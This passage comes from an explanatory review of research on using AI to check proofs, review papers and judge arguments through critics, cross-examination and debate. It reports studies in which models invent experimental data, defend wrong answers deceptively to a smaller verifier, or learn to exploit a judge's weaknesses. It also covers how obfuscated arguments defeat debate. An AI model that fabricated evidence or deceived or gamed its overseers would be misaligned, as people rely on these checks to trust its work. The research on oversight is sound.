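| Invented citations | The proof cites a theorem that doesn't exist, or misstates a real one | Compare each citation with the exact statement in its source |
| Misplaced effort | The proof explains routine steps at length and says "clearly" at the hard one | Make the prover label the key steps, and have the verifier check the labels |
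| Unstable plans | The model changes strategy whenever a step is difficult | Plan the proof separately, and decide after a failure whether to fix the proof, revise the plan or start again |
| Unfocused checking | A verifier with too many tasks misses serious errors | Check the structure first, then the individual steps |
| A changed problem | The proof adds an assumption or covers only a special case | Compare the statement with the original word by word |
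| One model's blind spots | A single model can't see its own weaknesses | Let several models write and check proofs in parallel |

A reader can find invented citations, misplaced effort and a changed problem in the finished proof. The other four failures are faults in the process that make bad proofs more likely or let them through. An and colleagues give no counts for these failures, though they describe invented or inaccurate citations as common when no agent was checking them. A changed problem may be the most deceptive of the seven, because the proof of the changed problem can be correct.

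QED's verifier receives the original problem and the finished proof, but not the prover's notes or failed attempts. It first checks that the problem is unchanged, the proof is complete, the citations are accurate and the parts fit together. It then examines the argument step by step. If the proof fails, the prover gets the verifier's report and tries again.

Early versions used the same model for proving and checking, but in separate calls. The verifier had no access to the prover's reasoning and still missed subtle flaws, which An and colleagues attribute to both calls reasoning in similar ways. They concluded that a fresh context wasn't enough and made the verification more independent.

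Their best result complicates that conclusion, because GPT-5.5 was both prover and verifier. It wrote 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17 of them, and the experts who proposed the problems accepted all 17. GPT-5.5 may be a better verifier than the models in the early versions, or the more structured checks may have made up for the shared habits. Evidence from other work is mixed too. o3 was strict with its own proofs, and in Sion and April's experiment on code, a verifier from a second provider found fewer faults than one that used the builder's model.

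An and colleagues report this result as a false-positive rate of 0 out of 17. This is the share of accepted proofs that were flawed, so it differs from the false-acceptance rate, which is the share of flawed proofs that were accepted. If the 17 were independent, the 95% upper limit on the share of accepted proofs that are flawed would be about 16%. They probably weren't, because QED solved only five of its 18 research projects, so several proofs must have been for the same project. The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound.

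### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with Lean proofs, for which people mainly need to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript.

The others have only a written argument. OpenAI says these results could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). The collection had been public for only a day by 7 October, too little time for outside mathematicians to have checked much of it. Anyone who uses a model to help check the unformalised manuscripts will not have the marking schemes that made ProofGrader accurate.

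## Reviewing research papers whose evidence does not support their claims

Readers have to take much of what a research paper describes on trust, because it happened elsewhere, in a laboratory or on a computer. A written proof, by contrast, has all its evidence on the page, so a good enough reader could check every step.

### What makes a paper sound

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, divide an empirical paper into four parts, each of which supports the next. A paper about an app that teaches reading might contain these:

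| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Method | A school gives the app to 40 randomly chosen seven-year-olds and not to 40 others |
| Result | The first group scores six points higher on a reading test |
| Conclusion | The app raised these children's scores |
| Finding | The app helps seven-year-olds at schools like this one learn to read |

The paper is sound if the method follows good practice and could plausibly produce the result, the result supports the conclusion, and the conclusion supports the finding. Soundness is separate from how convincing the paper is, which also depends on things like how well it is written. If the finding were that the app helps children of all ages, a careful reader could tell from the text alone that the paper overclaims, because it has no results for older children.

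But the text can't show whether the school ever ran the trial. Someone could invent the 80 children and write the same paper word for word, and a reviewer who sees only the text, however capable, would accept the honest and invented versions equally often. The reviewer can catch an invention only if it leaves traces in the text. For instance, ten whole-number answers can't average 3.47, but a careful inventor would avoid reporting an impossible average.

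### Breaking the logic of published papers

Dycke and Gurevych tested the part of the job that the text does allow, which is checking whether results, conclusions and findings fit together. They took 133 accepted papers from AI and language-processing conferences and had GPT-4o-mini damage the reasoning while changing as little else as possible. These examples are lightly paraphrased:

| Part damaged | Original | Damaged version |
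|---|---|---|
| Finding | A speech model beats text-only models and earlier speech models | It beats all existing models |
| Conclusion | A method raises accuracy by 5% | It also achieves "an even greater improvement of 7%", which no experiment measured |
| Result | ChatGPT has a consistency score of 0.907 | The score is 0.807, too low for the conclusion drawn from it |

Other edits to findings turned a correlation into a cause, reversed cause and effect, or removed a condition. This gave 391 damaged versions. Another 540 versions had harmless changes, such as British spelling, minor grammatical mistakes or a different layout. The harmless versions were needed because any change to the text may lead an automatic reviewer to write a different review.

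Twelve automatic reviewers then reviewed the originals and the edited versions. Nine paired a general model, such as GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3, with a prompt. The others were a multi-agent system and two models trained on peer reviews. A reviewer that noticed the damage should, on average, have made more comments about soundness, made a smaller share of positive comments and given a lower score. None of the twelve showed a statistically significant difference between damaged and harmless versions on any of these measures.

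Dycke and Gurevych checked that the method could detect a difference by building an artificial reviewer that knew about each flaw, mentioned it and lowered the score. Its reaction to the flaws was 1.70 times the usual variation between reviews of harmless versions, compared with 0.13 times for the best real reviewer.

This control shows that the method would detect a reviewer that caught every flaw, but it is less clear whether it would detect one that caught only a few. The artificial reviewer paraphrased a single review each time, while the real ones wrote each review from scratch, and their reviews of an original and a harmlessly edited version shared only 27–57% of their points. That much variation could hide an occasional correct objection. Some of the edits may also have been too slight to deserve a worse review. Three researchers checked a sample and judged that 90.2% of the edits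 damaged soundness, but their agreement was only 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) also found that models reacted too little to quality. The number of scientific concepts in GPT-4o's reviews rose by 5.7% from good papers to weak ones, compared with 50% in human reviews. Human reviewers aren't reliable either. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the researchers had inserted.

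### Papers with no experiments behind them

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers on AI without running any experiments. GPT-5 invented the data, then produced charts and text to match. Each paper used one of five kinds of surface manipulation, or all five together. Three models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed every paper.

The researchers chose two average scores as thresholds for acceptance by running the same reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading AI conference. The stricter threshold, 7, came closest to matching the conference's acceptance rate of 31.73%. The looser one, 6.667, was the lowest score above which a paper had an estimated 50% chance of being accepted by people.

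| Manipulation | Accepted, stricter threshold | Accepted, looser threshold | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Selective comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Impressive-looking statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| A proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
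| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

Since the stricter threshold accepts roughly 32% of real submissions, even the least successful invented papers did about as well as real ones, and the most successful did twice as well. If the real submissions stand in for sound papers, discrimination for papers with extraordinary improvements is about 0.32 − 0.67 = −0.35, which is worse than tossing a coin. The exact percentages are fragile, though, because the two thresholds differ by only one point from one of three reviewers, and that difference changes the acceptance rate by 15–18 percentage points. The study also has no invented papers without a manipulation, so we can't tell how much the manipulations helped beyond GPT-5's ordinary writing.

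Reviewers often raised an integrity concern about a paper but still scored it high enough for acceptance. o3 did this for 26–52% of the papers it flagged, depending on the manipulation. o4-mini did it for at least half, but it flagged so few papers that its percentages are unreliable.

Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies on 50 real and 50 invented papers. One added a fraud check to the normal review, and the other replaced the review with the check. In the table, flagged papers count as rejected, so discrimination is the share of invented papers flagged minus the share of real papers flagged.

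| Detector | Invented papers flagged | Real papers flagged | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, review with check | 81.6% | 44.9% | 0.37 |
| o3, check only | 98.0% | 84.0% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1, check only | 24.0% | 12.0% | 0.12 |
| GPT-4.1, review with check | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| o4-mini, review with check | 0.0% | 8.0% | −0.08 |
| o4-mini, check only | 64.0% | 74.0% | −0.10 |

The best detector carries some information. With about 50 papers of each kind, the 95% margin around its 0.37 is roughly ±0.18, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But it would wrongly flag almost half of honest authors, and its score is slightly inflated because it is the best of six. Adding the check also raised the panel's acceptance rate at the stricter threshold, from 28% to 44%. The study doesn't give these rates separately for real and invented papers, so some of the extra acceptances may have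 been deserved.

### Averaging reviewers who share a mistake

*BadScientist* includes a mathematical argument that a panel is more reliable than one reviewer. If each reviewer's random errors are independent, then:

Chance of a wrong decision ≤ exp(−*M*γ² / (2σ² + ⅔(*b* − *a*)γ))

Here *M* is the number of reviewers, σ² is the variance of one reviewer's score, and *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest possible scores. The margin γ is the distance between the threshold and the reviewers' average score over many repeated reviews. The bound shrinks exponentially as *M* grows.

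In the proof, a "wrong" decision is one that differs from the decision the reviewers' long-run average would give. The bound would be the same even if that average were far from what the paper deserves.

Suppose an invented paper deserves a 4, and the threshold is 7. Three reviewers could err in either of these ways:

| Errors | Scores | Average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated: +4, −1 and −3 | 8, 3, 1 | 4 | Reject |
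| Shared: all are impressed by the statistics and add 4, with a little noise | 8, 9, 7 | 8 | Accept |

Each reviewer's score is the score the paper deserves, plus an error that all the reviewers share, plus that reviewer's own noise. Averaging the scores divides the variance of the noise by the number of reviewers but leaves the shared error at 4.

Adding reviewers then makes the panel less reliable. The long-run average in the bottom row is 8, so the margin is 1. With scores from 1 to 10 and a variance of 1, the chance that a panel of three rejects the paper is at most exp(−3/8), or 69%. For a panel of 30, it is at most exp(−30/8), or about 2%, so the panel would accept the invented paper almost every time.

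Averaging does help with noise, and human reviewing is noisy. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report that the NeurIPS conference on two occasions had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

Averaging reviewers' scores also lets one generous reviewer pass a paper that two others doubt. At Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research led by AI agents, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 253 papers from 1 to 6, and a paper needed an average of 4 to reach the next stage. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30 and Gemini gave 4.23. A paper could advance with a 6 from Gemini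 and a 3 from each of the others. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that it left experiments unfinished or showed only the good results.

Pooling objections works better than averaging scores when reviewers miss different errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5, the best of 11 systems, caught 71, and all 11 together caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, as one would expect if its misses are systematic rather than random. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged either omission.

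A pooled list would also contain every reviewer's false objections. Litvak didn't measure these, but GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 errors. Someone would have to read every comment.

### What newer reviewers catch

The counterfactual study and *BadScientist* both used reviewing models from 2025 or earlier. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 357 errors planted in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general consistency, and ranged from subtle to blatant. The table lists some of the twelve systems and the share of errors each one found.

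| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on reviews | 1.1% | 1.7% |

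The errors most like those in the counterfactual study are contradictions between a paper's methods and results, or between its abstract and body. Excluding two small models that found almost nothing, reviewers caught an average of 41–45% of errors in the first group, which also included references to nonexistent evidence, and 69–81% in the second. Current models do notice some broken research logic. However, the two studies measure different things, because Zubeldia and colleagues counted whether a review mentioned the error, not whether the paper got a lower score. *BadScientist* shows that a reviewer can mention an error without lowering the paper's score.

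For most systems, fewer than 10% of complaints about unaltered papers were clearly false, according to a panel of models and automatic checks. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of these complaints were false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers.

Neither Litvak nor Zubeldia and colleagues used invented papers. An error planted in a real paper usually contradicts something else in the paper or something the reviewer knows. A paper that a model invents entirely can be consistent throughout, so better scores on planted errors don't show that newer reviewers would reject the papers in *BadScientist*.

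### Training a reviewer to make better objections

Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *PaperCritic*, trained a model to question a paper's soundness and ignore its novelty and style. They collected 23,215 review points about 989 ICLR submissions, 62% written by people and the rest by GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each point's premises were correct and whether the point cast serious doubt on a main claim or its central evidence. Only 27% of the points met both criteria, and 45% had wrong or doubtful premises. Three human experts who labelled a sample agreed with GPT-5.4 about as well as they agreed with one another.

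The training reward combines two quantities:

Precision = objections that pass both tests / all objections made

Recall = known good objections that the review covers / all known good objections

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A reviewer that makes one valid objection and misses nine others has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so its F1 is 0.18. The table gives results on 100 papers that the researchers kept out of training. They calculated each score separately for each paper and then averaged it across papers, so the average F1 in the last column can't be calculated from the average precision and recall in the other two.

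| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 11.3% | 29.6% | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 73.8% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0% | 55.2% | 39.3% |
| PaperCritic-4B (Qwen3-4B after training) | 47.4% | 51.4% | 45.1% |

A model with four billion parameters therefore beat much larger ones, mainly by making fewer bad objections. Claude Opus 5 still found far more of the good ones, so an editor who cared most about missing nothing, and had time to discard the bad ones, would prefer it. Both parts of the reward were necessary. When Ryu and colleagues stopped rewarding correct premises, precision fell to 13.1%, and when they stopped rewarding coverage, recall fell to 10.3%. The training also carried over to papers from Nature journals, where F1 rose from 22.7% to 58.7%.

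GPT-5.4 labelled the training data and also graded these results, so PaperCritic may have learned to write reviews that GPT-5.4 in particular rates highly. PaperCritic kept its lead when Gemini 3.8 Flash was the grader, which makes this less of a concern. The human evidence is thin because experts compared reviews of only seven papers. They preferred PaperCritic's review to DeepSeek's for five of them, and a result at least that good would happen by chance 23% of the time. PaperCritic works mainly from the paper's own text, so this kind of training can't teach it to detect an experiment that never took place. The study also measures only the objections PaperCritic raises, and did not test whether an editor using it would accept fewer unsound papers.

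### Real experiments, unsupported conclusions

Kirgis and colleagues studied research agents that did run their experiments. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect new data that differ from what a model for tables was meant to handle. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

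The agents searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues searched the code and logs and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had dropped their more impressive claims when the data didn't support them.

The problem was in the reasoning from results to findings. In the project on tables, the agent tried six signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal was useful. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". The failure of six signals is weak evidence that others would fail too. This error is much like removing a condition from a finding, which Dycke and Gurevych did on purpose. In the project on personas, the agent had chosen the traits by hand, and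 the expert thought one of its measures might be circular.

The agents' own AI reviewer raised many of these objections. For example, it noted that the failure of "six hand-designed statistics" doesn't show that nothing works. But it listed the objections among many minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

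The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Both papers were bad, so we can't tell from this whether the reviewer has good judgement or would reject any paper.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have favoured their own approach to the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in similar ways, so the result doesn't seem limited to one model. They haven't yet tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

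### What code, data and reruns add

A reviewer with only the text would have trouble telling the agents' honest papers from the invented ones in *BadScientist*. Kirgis and colleagues could tell that the experiments had taken place because they had the code and logs. Each further kind of access answers a question that the text leaves open:

| The reviewer also has | What it can check | What can still be wrong |
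|---|---|---|
| The cited papers | Whether the sources exist and support the claims | The paper's own results |
| The data | Whether the reported averages and tests are right | Someone may have invented the data |
| The code and the means to run it | Whether the code produces the reported numbers | The experiment may not test the claim |
| Logs of every run | Whether the authors left out failed attempts | The logs may be incomplete |
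| A new experiment by someone else | Whether the result holds again | Both experiments may share a flawed design |

Looking up references takes the least effort of these checks. At Agents4Science, an automatic search flagged at least one possibly invented reference in 56% of the submissions.

Zubeldia and colleagues provide some evidence on whether tools help AI reviewers find errors, although their reviewers recalculated numbers printed in the papers and didn't rerun the original experiments. With the same detailed instructions, letting Claude Opus 4.7 run code raised its detection of numerical errors in astrophysics from 79.1% to 91.1%, and of mathematical errors from 55.0% to 71.4%. Running code made no significant difference in machine learning, where the papers contained less to calculate.

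Tools help only if the reviewer uses them. Given the one-sentence prompt, the same agent read the paper and replied without writing any scripts. Even with detailed instructions, it never opened a cited astrophysics paper, although it could have, and caught 26.7% of the citation errors. Skepthical, a system by the same researchers, must retrieve the cited papers and caught 46.7%. It also uses models from three companies, which may explain part of the gap. In machine learning, where the models seem to have learned the literature better, retrieval gave no advantage.

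A paper can also pass a rerun and still be unsound. An agent that invents a dataset could supply code that produces the paper's numbers from it, and the rerun would succeed. One of the honest agents wrote a single script that reproduced all its results, and the experts still rejected its paper, because reproducing the numbers doesn't make the conclusion follow from them. Judging whether the conclusion follows took people who had spent months on the same question, and they spent days on the review, which is why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers.

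## Critics, cross-examination and debate

Few arguments are read by someone who has already spent months on the same question. Instead, another model can look for the weakest point in an argument, and a judge, who may be a person or a less capable model, can rule on that point without having to understand the whole argument. This works only if the other model finds a real flaw when there is one and doesn't invent one otherwise.

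### One bad argument, attacked in three ways

Suppose an organiser asks a model whether 300 people can leave a concert hall within three minutes. The model argues:

1. The hall has three exits.
2. Each exit lets 40 people through per minute.
3. Together, the exits let 120 people through per minute.
4. So 300 people need 2.5 minutes.

The arithmetic is right, but the caretaker locks the stage door at 6 p.m., so an evening audience has only two exits and needs 3.75 minutes to leave.

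A critic writes a list of objections for the judge to weigh. It might object that 40 people per minute is optimistic, that the argument counts a door the caretaker locks in the evening, and that the law requires four exits for 300 people. The organiser can check the claim about the door with a phone call. The claim about the law sounds expert, but the critic may have invented it, and checking it takes longer.

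A cross-examiner takes one claim at a time and accepts it, rejects it or asks for support. If a model claims that three exits will be open during a concert, the cross-examiner might ask which three. The model then has to name the stage door as one of them, and the cross-examiner can ask when that door is locked. A careless cross-examiner would accept the reply that all exits are open whenever the hall is in use.

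In a debate, one model argues that the hall can empty in time and another argues that it can't. The second says the stage door will be locked. The first replies that the caretaker unlocks it for concerts, and the second answers that no caretaker is on the rota that night. The organiser now needs to check only one line of the rota. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from software, where a dispute about a large code change narrows to which version of a library is running.

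### Where the methods came from

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. They proved that if two debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with little computing power can correctly decide very hard problems by watching them break the problems into ever smaller parts. They also ran a small experiment in which debaters helped a limited judge classify an image by revealing information about it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) later calculated how much of a debate the judge has to read. Its upper bound grows with the logarithm of the size of the computation in dispute, so making the computation a thousand times larger adds only a fixed amount to the bound.

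Critics have a more practical origin. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes 2022 experiments in which Saunders and colleagues had models write critiques of summaries. Readers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than readers who didn't. That figure doesn't measure how many bad objections the readers had to discard. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI extended the idea to code. They paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in model-written programs, then used the results to train critics to find bugs.

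### Rejecting a flawed solution and locating the flaw

Most later studies measured only whether the judge reached the right verdict. A judge can reject a bad argument for the wrong reason, so Recchia and colleagues assembled five datasets in which experts recorded what was wrong with each flawed solution.

| Dataset | Contents | Where the flaws came from | Who checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 problems in mathematics, science and finance | GPT-4 altered correct solutions | The researchers |
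| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 graduate-level science questions | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and experts made most of them subtler | Specialists, mostly with PhDs |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions | GPT-4's own answers, 80% of them wrong | Two clinicians per question |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both right and wrong answers | Two or three specialists, sentence by sentence |
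| Python650 | 648 programming problems | GPT-4 put bugs into half of the programs | Two programmers per problem |

Checking the flaws was hard even for experts. The clinicians could search online and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, yet each agreed with the official answer only 51–59% of the time. Recchia and colleagues set aside 97 medical questions on which neither clinician chose the official answer.

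They then had models judge whether each solution was sound and describe any error. Another model checked whether the description matched the experts'. The table gives the results for two of the five models.

| Dataset | Model | Flawed solutions rejected | Flaw correctly described | Sound solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | o3-mini | 98.9% | 74.7% | 23.2% |
| Modified TheoremQA | GPT-4o | 82.2% | 52.2% | 28.9% |
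| GPQA Diamond Plus | o3-mini | 95.8% | 61.8% | 44.5% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | GPT-4o | 74.9% | 41.0% | 34.1% |
| Adversarial MedQA | o3-mini | 78.1% | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial MedQA | GPT-4o | 47.8% | 30.2% | 1.6% |

On the science questions, o3-mini rejected almost every flawed solution, but in about a third of those rejections it gave a reason other than the error the experts had recorded. Some of these mismatches may be differences in wording or in where an error begins. Even a model that had the correct and flawed solutions side by side matched the experts only 73.8% of the time.

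Flaws were hardest to describe in arguments that reached the right verdict. In one test, the arguments were right about whether a program worked but gave a faulty explanation. The models identified the fault in 7–24% of cases, and human programmers did so in 26%. The low human figure suggests that the experts often disagreed about what the fault was. Such arguments are common. The programmers found problems in 323 of the 648 GPT-4 arguments that gave the right verdict on a program.

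All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages say little about what a current critic would miss.

### Objections that sound expert and are wrong

The last column of the table indirectly measures how often models invent objections. The prompt asked for any errors, so a model that rejected a sound solution had usually described a problem that wasn't there. On the science questions, o3-mini rejected 44.5% of the sound solutions. If 90 of 100 solutions were sound, it would reject about 40 of those and nearly all of the 10 flawed ones, so four out of five of its rejections would be wrong. On the medical questions, it rejected none of the 62 sound answers. The datasets differ in subject, writing style and the origin of the flaws, so it's hard to tell which of these caused the gap in rejection rates.

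Python650 comes closer than a false-alarm rate to measuring whether a judge would believe a critic's objections. For every program, including the correct ones, GPT-4 wrote an argument that the program contained a bug. If a plain request didn't produce such an argument, the researchers told GPT-4 to imagine a manipulative programmer making a persuasive case for a bug that doesn't exist. Judges then decided whether each argument was accurate.

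| Judge | Misleading arguments rejected | Accurate arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Human programmers | 91.6% | 93.4% |
| o3-mini | 86.7% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o | 65.4% | 82.0% |

The study doesn't separate misleading defences of faulty programs from misleading attacks on correct ones. Its results may also overstate how well judges would do in other fields. A programmer can run the program on the input that supposedly breaks it, but the concert organiser can't test a claim about fire law that way.

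### Cross-examining an answer before reporting it

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, use cross-examination to decide which of a model's answers to report and which to hold back. They call the method prover–verifier deliberation:

1. A model called the prover chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five claims that can each be checked separately.
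2. Another model, the verifier, accepts the argument, rejects it for a clear error, or challenges the claim with the weakest support.
3. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer, and the verifier rules again. The verifier gets up to 12 turns.
4. The system reports the answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. Other answers can go to a person or a stronger model.

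The verifier often accepted the argument immediately, so a challenge-first variant requires it to challenge at least one claim before accepting. The table gives results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The bottom row shows a simpler method with no verifier, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers eight times and the system reports the answer if all eight agree.

| Method | Questions reported | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the rest | Model calls per question |
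|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, examined by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% | About 3 |
| The same pair, challenge first | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% | About 6 |
| GPT-5.4, examined by GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% | About 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, examined by Gemini Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% | About 4 |
| Eight answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 8 |

When Haiku challenged first, the reported answers were more accurate, but fewer questions got an answer. Asking Sonnet each question eight times gave more accurate answers than this variant, and to more questions, but took about two more calls per question. This weakens the case for cross-examination, although the two methods catch different mistakes. The eight answers agreed on a wrong choice for 12 questions. Cross-examination held back 8 of these, but also 27 questions on which the agreed choice was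 right. Reporting only the answers that passed both tests gave 96.3% accuracy on 54% of the questions.

Flash-Lite's figures show the cost of poor objections. It held back 43% of Gemini's answers, and 90.7% of those were right.

In a follow-up, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, sorted the results by whether the prover's initial answer was right, which makes it possible to calculate discrimination. On GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted 101 of Sonnet's 151 right answers and 7 of its 47 wrong ones without a change, for a discrimination of 0.67 − 0.15 = 0.52. (Their accuracy figure for this pair, 93.5% on 55% of the questions, differs from both figures in the table, although they draw on the same project's runs.)

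On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions, Haiku accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no sign that an answer was right. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenges claims it half understands and accepts those it can't assess. That would explain a negative discrimination score, but this one is small enough to be due to chance. With GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, discrimination on the same questions was 0.37.

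Zhang and colleagues also gave Sonnet the right answer and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these defences, and 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model. Both rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes, probably because honest mistakes occur mostly on hard questions, which are also hard for Haiku, while the deception test included easy ones. A prover trained to get past Haiku could do much better than one only told to deceive.

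### What debate does for a judge

Many experiments on debate have given the debaters information that the judge lacks, such as a story the judge can't read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) contrasts this with tasks such as coding, where the judge can see both the task and the proposed answer. This difference seems to affect how much debate helps. In the earlier studies that Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate helped judges who couldn't see the source text, but it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

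Carro and colleagues ran new experiments with 507 people, using questions about little-known scientific and technical developments. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded exploratory research. Each person chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In a set-up called consultancy, other people questioned a single model that argued for one assigned answer, right or wrong.

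| Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, weighted vote after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The improvement from debate was statistically significant for people, but their final accuracy was only 57.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give a margin of error of about ten points either way. The debate group also started about ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not significant.

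Results were less consistent for model judges. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance, but in most settings debate did not help the models as much as it helped people. When several similar judges discussed a case, those in the minority abandoned a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. Adding judges who think alike can therefore make a panel less accurate.

Debate can also supply a training signal. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues in which training by debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on a model's feedback. But in a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, debaters trained on mathematics also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

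### Flaws that neither side can find

Cross-examination and debate both depend on someone finding the flaw. Zhang and colleagues calculate what happens when a reviewer checks at random instead. If a conference schedule must meet 100 requirements and breaks one, a random check has only a 1% chance of exposing the problem. If the reviewer carries out 90% of checks correctly, more than 300 checks must pass to bring the chance of accepting such a schedule down to 5%.

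In an obfuscated argument, neither debater can do better than this. Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it arose unplanned in debate experiments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain it with prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that 91 is prime because no number from 2 to 30, 31 to 60, or 61 to 90 divides it. The opponent knows that 7 × 13 = 91, so it challenges the range from 2 to 30, then a smaller range, and finally the number 7. The judge divides 91 by 7 and rejects the claim.

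Now suppose the number has hundreds of digits and is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use the Miller–Rabin test to learn quickly that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. The dishonest debater can still divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains none. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which. Whichever range it picks, the judge will almost certainly find nothing wrong. If an argument has one flaw and is split into ten parts at each of six steps, choosing at random leads to the flaw in one debate in a million.

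Letting the opponent win by saying there must be a flaw somewhere wouldn't help, because the opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the opponent's job. The prover still breaks its claim into subclaims, but the opponent, now called the estimator, only has to give the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches one that a person can judge. In the final round:

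Prover's reward = direction × (judge's verdict − estimator's probability)

The verdict is 1 for true and 0 for false. The direction is +1 if the prover said the probability was too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Earlier rounds use a similar reward, based on whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent from one round to the next.

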